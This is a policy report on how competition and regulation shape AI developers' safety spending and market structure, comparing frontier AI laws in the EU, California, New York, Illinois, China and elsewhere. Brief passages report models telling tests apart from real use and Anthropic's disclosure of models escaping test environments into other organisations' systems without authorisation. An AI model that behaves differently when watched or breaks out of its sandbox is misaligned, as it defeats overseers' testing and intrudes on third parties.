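# Market competition and regulation in AI development: their effects on safety and market structure across jurisdictions

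## The AI market and the question of safety incentives

A few companies build frontier models, which are artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. These companies compete for customers, capital and technical leadership. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on frontier models, which write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities can help someone break into a computer network or develop a weapon, and a model may act in ways its developer never intended. Developers can lower these risks by testing models before release, adding safeguards and holding back any model that fails the tests, but these measures take money and time.

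Does rivalry make developers spend less on safety than they otherwise would? Does regulation change that, or does it mostly change who can afford to compete? Regulation's effects on safety and competition can conflict. A testing requirement, for example, might make every developer more careful but also push smaller ones out of the market.

Some AI executives have themselves questioned whether competition undermines safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom", in which rivals each lower their standards because the others might. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI also thought AI development needed to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the danger but noted that Anthropic was winning the race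 at the time, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. This is a fair reason for caution, because a leader loses less than its pursuers if everyone slows down together. Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Much of the policy dispute is about whether the law should require developers to do so.

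### The developers in late 2026

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, now appears to have higher revenue than OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported sales of $17 billion for the three months to the end of September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company listed its shares in November and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put its value at about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading.

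OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) put its annualised revenue at the end of November at roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below its own target. OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet and expected to burn $45 billion during the year. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) put its latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion, while Nolan put Anthropic's at $567 million. Investors are still funding OpenAI. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a deal in early November, although by December the company was struggling to complete a $20 billion round.

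Anthropic probably leads OpenAI in revenue, but by less than the raw figures suggest. Multiplying Anthropic's quarterly revenue by four gives $68 billion, compared with OpenAI's $50 billion, but the two companies count revenue differently. According to Goldman Sachs analysts cited by Zhao Ying in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, a report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, Anthropic counts everything that customers spend on its models through cloud partners and then books the partners' cut as a cost, while OpenAI reports revenue net of such cuts. Annualised revenue is also an informal measure, which companies usually calculate by extrapolating from a month or a quarter to a full year.

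Google, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX also build large models, and all four can fund them with revenue from their other businesses. Forlini reported that Google's latest model, Neon, was taking market share, and that Amazon had just released Ergo, its first open model.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, compete with American developers mainly by releasing such models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) mentions a recent example, M4 from the Chinese company MiniMax, which has 2.74 trillion parameters and is optimised for chips from Huawei and Alibaba. Europe's best-known developer, Mistral of Paris, also publishes the weights of many of its models. It has a far smaller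 budget, and in September 2025 it announced a funding round of €1.7 billion.

These followers hold down prices even where they trail in capability. Zhao said the price of Anthropic's tokens (the fragments of text by which developers measure and charge for use) was at a record low, and blamed deep discounts from Meta, Google and Chinese open-weight developers. Nolan reported that, according to Anthropic's accounts, price cuts and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

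### What makes entry costly

A barrier to entry is a cost or rule that burdens new firms more than established ones. The cost structure of AI production creates a large one. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) explains that developing a model has a high fixed cost, while serving each additional user costs little. The firm with the most customers can therefore spread the fixed cost across more of them, and what it learns from their use may improve its next model.

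Chips are the largest expense for AI developers. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, most of it on computing power and infrastructure. It told investors that computing power bought at short notice costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A start-up that data-centre owners wouldn't trust with a ten-year commitment has to pay the higher price. Suppliers are often also rivals. inter.capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, an investor's profile, lists Anthropic's agreements to use Amazon's chips, Google's chips and SpaceX's Colossus data centres. The SpaceX contract costs Anthropic $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

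Capital is the next obstacle, since developers have to pay their costs before they have customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's fundraising before its listing at $141 billion.

Staff are scarce because few people have trained a model at this scale, and most of them already work for a leading developer. Keeping them is expensive. In one quarter, Anthropic booked $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. But employees can still leave and take what they know with them, as Anthropic's founders did.

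Established developers also have an advantage in distribution, because a newcomer with an equally good model would still have to find buyers. Google can place a model inside a search engine and a phone that people already use. Anthropic reaches many business customers through cloud companies, which take a share of the sale.

Open weights lower some of these barriers but not others. A small firm can download a strong model, adapt it and sell a product without paying for the original training. It has entered the market for AI services but not the contest to build frontier models. A regulation can easily affect one kind of entry without affecting the other.

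### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl index (in full, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index), which squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the results. Suppose four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the index, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. The US competition authorities' 2023 merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight, so mergers raise the index noticeably. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, it would rise to 3,400.

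Calculating a concentration index for the AI market is easier than measuring the market shares that go into it. Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, Google's model revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business, and an open-weight model that a company downloads and runs on its own machines may produce no revenue. The index would also differ depending on whether shares were measured by revenue, users or computing power.

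Competition can be strong even when the concentration index is high. A few well-funded firms can compete hard on prices and release dates, as Anthropic's discounts suggest. The formal race models address the separate question of whether a race among three developers is safer than a race among ten.

### Why a developer might spend too little

An externality is a cost that a firm's action imposes on others, so the firm has little reason to count it. If a developer releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million. If another month of testing would cost $20 million and halve that chance, it would reduce the expected harm by $50 million, for a net gain to society of $30 million.

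Now suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of any damage, with third parties bearing the rest. The test would still cost the developer $20 million but save it only $5 million in expected damage, so it would skip the test even if it had no competitors.

Competition adds to the problem. If the month's delay also shifts $10 million of profit to a competitor, the developer's cost rises to $30 million, although society loses nothing from the transfer. The developer would then run the test only if it bore at least 60% of the harm (30 divided by 50), up from 40% (20 divided by 50).

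The example separates two problems that people often treat as one. A common rule, meaning a limit or duty that binds every competitor, would remove the $10 million penalty for going slowly, but it would not make the test profitable for a firm that bears a tenth of the harm. Such a firm would not want to join a voluntary pact and would have a reason to evade a compulsory rule that nobody enforced.

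In practice, developers bear some of the cost of failure. Customers leave a product that leaks their data or wrecks their code, so competition may well increase spending on the kinds of safety that buyers can see. It is doubtful whether competition does the same for harms to people outside the contract, and especially for harms too large for anyone to pay for. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

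A company can also legally commit itself to consider harm to others. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its legal duty as a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people it affects, and a stated public purpose. How much this duty offsets commercial pressure is uncertain. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research.

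### Three legal tools

Governments can act before release, after harm, or on the market itself.

Pre-release duties apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. They require a developer to test the model, report the results, or publish a safety framework, a document saying how the developer will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They described most risk management as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn parts of it into law. They also reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which weakens any duty to test because a dangerous ability can go unnoticed.

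Liability makes a developer pay for damage after it happens. In the example above, it raises the developer's share of the harm from a tenth towards the whole and lets the firm decide which precautions are worth buying. Victims must still prove what caused their loss, and a firm cannot pay out more than it has. A start-up with a few million dollars therefore has little to lose in court, however much damage its model might do, while Anthropic has a great deal to lose, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

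Competition law governs mergers, agreements between rivals and the abuse of a dominant position. It protects the competitive process but does not set safety standards. It can even hinder safety efforts, since an enforcer may view an agreement among competitors to delay their products as a cartel.

Whatever its legal form, a rule can affect developers through four channels:

- It can add a fixed cost, which weighs most on the firm with the fewest sales to spread it over.
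- It can set a floor under all rivals, so that a careful firm loses no ground to a careless one.
- It can give buyers and officials information that lets them tell safe models from unsafe ones.
- It can attach a penalty to unsafe conduct, which makes that conduct less profitable.

One law may work through several of these channels at once, so its effects on safety and on market entry need separate evidence.

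### The kinds of evidence

Bengio and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes faster than evidence of its risks accumulates, officials may entrench ineffective rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. Evidence on the effects of competition and regulation is also slow to arrive, because the laws are new and safety is hard to measure. A large testing budget does not guarantee a safe model, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about a risk of one in a hundred. Researchers have therefore studied the two questions in several ways, each of which misses something.

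| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Legal texts | Who owes which duty, and from what date | Whether firms comply, or would have acted the same way without the law |
| Economic models | What follows from stated assumptions about costs, prizes and risks | Whether real developers fit the assumptions |
| Laboratory experiments | Whether changing one condition changes what participants do | Whether companies with billions at stake would do likewise |
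| Statistical studies | How investment, entry or concentration moved after a rule took effect, compared with places or firms outside it | What happened to safety, which the data seldom record |
| Surveys and cost estimates | What firms expect to pay and how they say they will respond | What they actually spend; some respondents gain from a high figure |
| Developers' conduct | Real decisions about testing, release and delay | What the same firm would have done without its rivals or without the law |
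| Legislative histories | How a bill changed, and who pressed for the changes | How much any one group's pressure mattered |
| Competition cases | Contracts, mergers and market power that an authority examined | Conduct that no authority investigated, or effects on safety that no one asked about |

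## What the law asks of AI developers in the European Union and the United States

The European Union regulates frontier models through one statute, the AI Act, which applies in all member countries. The United States has no equivalent federal statute. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, while the Trump administration has opposed state regulation and relied on voluntary agreements with developers.

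All four laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation that triggers legal duties. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation a computer performs during training. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, since a small, efficient model can be more capable than a larger one, but a developer can estimate it before training begins. The EU's strictest duties for models start at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the states' duties start at ten times that amount, 10²⁶.

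California acted first, passing SB 53 in September 2025 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gave New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act its present form. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

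| | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| Who must comply | Any developer offering such a model in the EU | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | As in California | As in California |
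| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶ FLOP; "large" also means revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Large developers follow a safety framework and report on risks from internal use | California's, plus registration every two years and a fee | California's, plus yearly registration, a fee and an audit |
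| Publication | Summary of training content; under the Code of Practice, summaries of safety documents where needed | Transparency report; large developers add their framework and risk summaries | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
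| Outside audit | No compliance audit; the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | None | None | Yearly, for large developers |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State Attorney General | Attorney General and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General and the state emergency management agency |

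### Two tiers of models in the EU

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. As a rule of thumb, guidelines from the European Commission (the EU's executive body), though not the Act itself, put a model in this class if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists two baseline duties for developers of these models: keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Developers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training.

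Developers who release open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties, which helps universities and start-ups that do so. The exemption does not cover models in the upper tier.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The developer must notify the Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, so training with less compute does not guarantee that a developer avoids this classification.

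Upper-tier developers must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Act is vague about what these duties involve, including how many tests are enough and who should run them.

The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models supplies much of the detail. Nearly 1,000 participants helped draft it, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the duties in the Act and show the Commission how it does so.

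Outside evaluation was among the most disputed parts of the Code. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators unless they cannot find adequate experts or the new model is similar to one already considered safe. CSIS reported that companies thought this requirement went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Both exceptions could be wide, because few people are qualified to test a frontier model and most new models resemble an older one in some way.

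Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

### What the Commission can do

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can now demand information, gain access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission's AI Office does this work. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* noted that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, even if its headquarters are outside Europe.

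The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets unusually intrusive rules on access. Officials can ask for everything the developer's own employees can reach, including source code, model weights and the computers that host the model. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests, but must consider any contracts those experts have had with model developers over at least the previous year.

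In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. But before issuing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. A temporary ban could easily cost a company more than the fine if it is trying to release a model ahead of a rival.

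It is unclear how often the Commission will use these powers. It describes its first tool of choice as "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss problems with a developer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cited a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

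The Act sets different maximum fines for different breaches. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum for developers of general-purpose models as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The often-quoted figure of €35 million or 7% applies to prohibited practices, such as social scoring.

A frontier developer could still face the higher ceiling on fines. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices. The ninth, which applies from December 2026, concerns systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the ban covers both systems designed for this purpose and systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material because the developer has not installed adequate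 safeguards. A general image generator could therefore break the rule.

The Act's rules for high-risk AI cover particular uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. They were due in August 2026, but technical standards were late, and the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The delay does not change the duties on general-purpose models. It mostly benefits companies that build applications, including many small ones, although a frontier developer that sold its own recruitment tool would benefit too.

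### Three states with nearly the same law

California's SB 53 defines two categories of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois adopted both thresholds.

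Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, stating basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments for the public, and report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from using their models internally.

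The penalties apply to even fewer developers. In all three states, the main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP is legally required to publish and report, but that clause sets no fine if it does not.

The state laws also cover a narrower range of harms than the EU's. They deal with catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The EU's Code adds risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

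Many worrying events would not count as critical safety incidents. For example, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. A state would probably require a report of such a case only if someone was hurt or the model had deceived its developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe.

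New York's main addition is a dedicated supervisory office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will receive reports from 1 January 2027 and can write further rules. Large developers will pay for it in proportionate shares. They also need a current disclosure statement, listing their owners and contacts, before they can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles a licence, but nothing in the statute allows the office to reject a statement because the model looks dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees.

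Illinois goes furthest of the three states. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires a yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this audit as the big step beyond the other two states. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The law also makes failure to arrange an audit an offence in itself, with the same $1 million and $3 million penalty ceilings as other violations.

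The auditor checks compliance, so it could catch a developer that skipped tests it had promised to run. It has no duty to test the model itself or to decide whether the promised tests were good enough. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, and may have few to choose from. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warned that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

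Lawyers disagree about whether having three state laws is itself a burden. Levi and colleagues wrote of "an emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described a common regulatory model taking shape. The texts mostly support the second view. A developer that follows the strictest version of each duty (a 72-hour incident report, yearly registration, an annual audit) will have done nearly everything the three laws require. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) expected many developers to do this wherever their customers are. Such a developer still has to deal with three sets of officials, and New York's office may add requirements.

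### Federal orders and voluntary agreements

Congress can preempt, or override, state AI laws by passing a statute, but a president cannot do so simply by signing an order. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, therefore works indirectly. According to the University of Turku, the order directs the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considers "onerous" and the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. States with such laws could also lose some federal funding. The order's stated aim, according to a legal note on Mondaq, is a "minimally burdensome national standard".

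Dunne credited the order with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas to roll back or narrow their legislation, but Illinois still passed SB 315 seven months later. Developers have to follow the state laws until a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

All three states can let developers follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also includes independent audits.

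The administration became more interested in safety after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. CSIS reported that the White House briefly considered a government review of the most capable systems before release. The order Trump signed in June created only a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to their models before release. But that month the government also issued a binding export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

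The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of the federal testing. It has agreements with developers for pre-deployment evaluation, or testing models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before release. According to CSIS, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing these agreements by June 2026. CSIS's list does not include Meta or Amazon. The tests can give officials an early warning, and developers may learn something from them. But a company in a hurry can decline to sign, and rivals that signed have no assurance that it will test as carefully as they do.

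The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is broader and equally voluntary. Its signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino described the four layers of control they agreed to:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
- A separate internal team checks that those controls work.
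- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the findings and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

On paper, this goes beyond California's law, which requires no outside audit, but the Accord creates no regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". According to the text, laws or regulations might eventually follow.

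State law could give the Accord some legal force. If a large developer copied the four layers into its published safety framework, California law would require it to follow them, and a state could fine it if it didn't. A developer that wanted to avoid this liability could follow the Accord without including it in its framework.

### What the differences mean for competitors

None of these laws requires a developer to get official approval or wait a set period before releasing a model. The states allow developers to publish a transparency report on the same day as the model. The main delay comes from testing, and the amount of testing depends largely on what the developer has promised or, in Europe, on what the Commission will accept.

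State law leaves room for a race to the bottom because a state can fine a large developer for breaking its safety framework, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for that framework. A company that promises to hold back a dangerous model takes on a legal risk that a rival with vaguer promises avoids. If its rivals relax their promises, it can do the same, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Publication probably discourages some backsliding, since customers, employees and journalists might object. The European Commission has a stronger power, because it can order a developer to reduce a risk even if the developer is following its own framework. Only EU law therefore comes close to a common rule on how safe a model must be, and much depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets it.

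California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $17 billion. If its revenue continued at that rate for a full year, an EU fine of 3% of its turnover would be about $2 billion.

In the earlier example, an extra month of testing costs a developer $30 million, including profit lost to a competitor, and saves only $5 million in damage that it would have to pay for. The developer needs another $25 million of incentive to run the test. If skipping the test broke its framework, first-violation fines in all three states would total at most $3 million. A $2 billion EU fine would provide the missing incentive if the developer thought it had at least a 1.25% chance of paying it. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a state can fine each violation separately, so the real gap between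 EU and state fines may be smaller. A public finding that a company broke its safety promises could also hurt it more than the fine.

Foreign rivals are formally subject to the same rules. The EU's duties apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, and New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated in the state. Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment. So in principle, Chinese developers do not gain an advantage over American ones by being exempt. But officials will find it harder to collect a fine from a company that posts its weights online and has no local staff, sales or assets.

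Companies that adapt someone else's model have much lighter legal duties. The US state laws seem to exclude a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model, because they cover only developers who use the threshold amount of compute themselves. The EU imposes light transparency duties on such companies. The heaviest duties therefore affect entry into frontier development more than entry into the market for AI services.

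### A worked example

A hypothetical developer trained a model using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, had revenue of $200 million last year, and offers the model in the EU and in all three states.

In the EU, the model is at three times the upper threshold, so its developer has the four duties for models with systemic risk as well as all the baseline duties (technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content). It must also notify the Commission. Its low revenue does not exempt it from any of these duties or proportionately lower its maximum fine, which is €15 million or 3% of annual revenue, whichever is higher. Since 3% of its $200 million revenue is only $6 million, the €15 million maximum applies. Even if a euro were worth just one dollar, that would be 7.5% of its annual revenue, compared with 3% for a company the size of Anthropic.

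The same developer has no duties under the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Its model used 30% of the 10²⁶ FLOP needed to qualify it as a frontier developer, and higher revenue would not make it one. At the federal level, it could offer its model for testing before release, but the June 2026 order does not require it to.

Now suppose the developer grows:

| Training compute and previous year's revenue | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
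|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $200 million | Baseline duties and all four systemic-risk duties | None |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $200 million | No change | Transparency and incident reports, but no framework, registration or audit |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $600 million | No change | All duties, including the Illinois audit |

The EU rules apply to this developer while it is still small, when the fixed cost of compliance is largest relative to its sales. The state rules apply only once it has more revenue and can more easily afford to comply. This approach protects smaller competitors better but leaves a gap in safety, because a model's danger does not depend on its owner's revenue. A new company with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any sales could train one of the world's most capable models and still not be required to have a safety framework in any of the three states.

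In May 2026, about fifteen models were, like the one in this example, above the EU's upper threshold but below the states', according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI cited by CSIS. Epoch had found only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP, all from OpenAI or xAI. The true number is probably higher, because developers often keep their training compute secret. This secrecy also makes the thresholds harder to apply, since officials may have to rely on a developer's own figure to determine whether a model qualifies. California has asked its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

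The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing developer gets some time to prepare. If the company in the example trained its larger model in 2027 and its revenue passed $500 million that year, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. The Illinois requirement to hire an auditor would apply 90 days later, at the end of March.

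## What the law asks in China, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea

China is the only one of these four countries where officials check a chatbot before the public can use it. South Korea has a broad AI law but has so far deferred its fines, which are small. Japan's AI law has no fines, and the United Kingdom has no AI law.

| | China | United Kingdom | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
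| Main measures | Interim Measures on generative AI (August 2023); labelling rules (September 2025) | Existing laws only | AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025 | AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 |
| Who must comply | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Anyone already covered by data, consumer or online safety law | Mainly the government; companies should cooperate | Companies whose AI affects Korean users or markets |
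| Before release | Security assessment and filing | No AI-specific duty; voluntary testing | No duty | Check whether the system is "high-impact"; assess the risks of the largest models |
| Enforcer | Cyberspace Administration of China | Existing regulators | None | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Penalty | Suspension, or fines under other laws | Fines under existing laws | None | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), deferred until at least January 2027 |

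### China's checks before release

China's Interim Measures for generative AI have applied since August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers any general chatbot. Research and tools that a company uses only internally are exempt.

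The company runs the first tests itself. A 2024 technical standard requires it to write at least 2,000 test questions and try at least 1,000 of them on the model, which must answer 90% of those acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so that a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything. Provincial officials then run their own checks and send the application to Beijing. This is legally a filing, but it works much like a licence, because the company cannot launch until officials accept it. By the end of 2024, officials had accepted 302 services.

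The standard lists 31 risks, nearly all of which concern a model's output. They include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A chatbot could pass tests for these risks and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. A national AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it is only guidance. Developers therefore largely decide for themselves how to handle the most severe risks, as Moonshot did when it removed cyberattack material from a model's training data.

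Since September 2025, companies in China have also had to give AI-generated content one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata that software can read. Online platforms must check for the metadata label and warn users when they find it. These rules deal with deception and do little about other harms.

Regulators can warn a company that breaks the Interim Measures, order it to fix the problem or suspend its service. Fines come under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, which since January 2026 has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious breaches. Suspension is probably a bigger threat than a fine to a company with millions of users.

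### Price wars among Chinese developers

In May 2024 DeepSeek began charging 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) for a million tokens of input. Within weeks, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97% and Baidu made two of its own free. Low prices help customers and can help start-ups that build on other companies' models. They also leave developers with less money, including for safety work that customers don't notice.

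The Chinese government has objected to price wars, though not for safety reasons. In 2025 it began a campaign against "involution", its term for competition so fierce that companies exhaust themselves without getting ahead. The campaign mostly targeted industries such as electric cars and solar panels. That August, an official at the state planning agency said China would also avoid disorderly competition in AI, mainly by discouraging provinces from all funding the same kinds of projects.

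This would be hard to turn into a rule on AI prices. China's Price Law already bans selling below cost to drive out rivals, but a price can cover the electricity and chips needed to answer a question without recovering the cost of training. Whether that price is below cost depends on how officials allocate training costs. A price floor would also protect developers' profits without requiring them to spend any of the money on safety.

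### China's proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of exports that are banned or need a licence. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 23 of them are related to AI. The proposed bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, AI agents that serve defence or core government work, and some designs for advanced AI chips.

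Under the draft, a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreign customers could still use one through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would go through simpler licensing. The controls could still slow a release if a developer had to get a licence before publishing a new model's weights.

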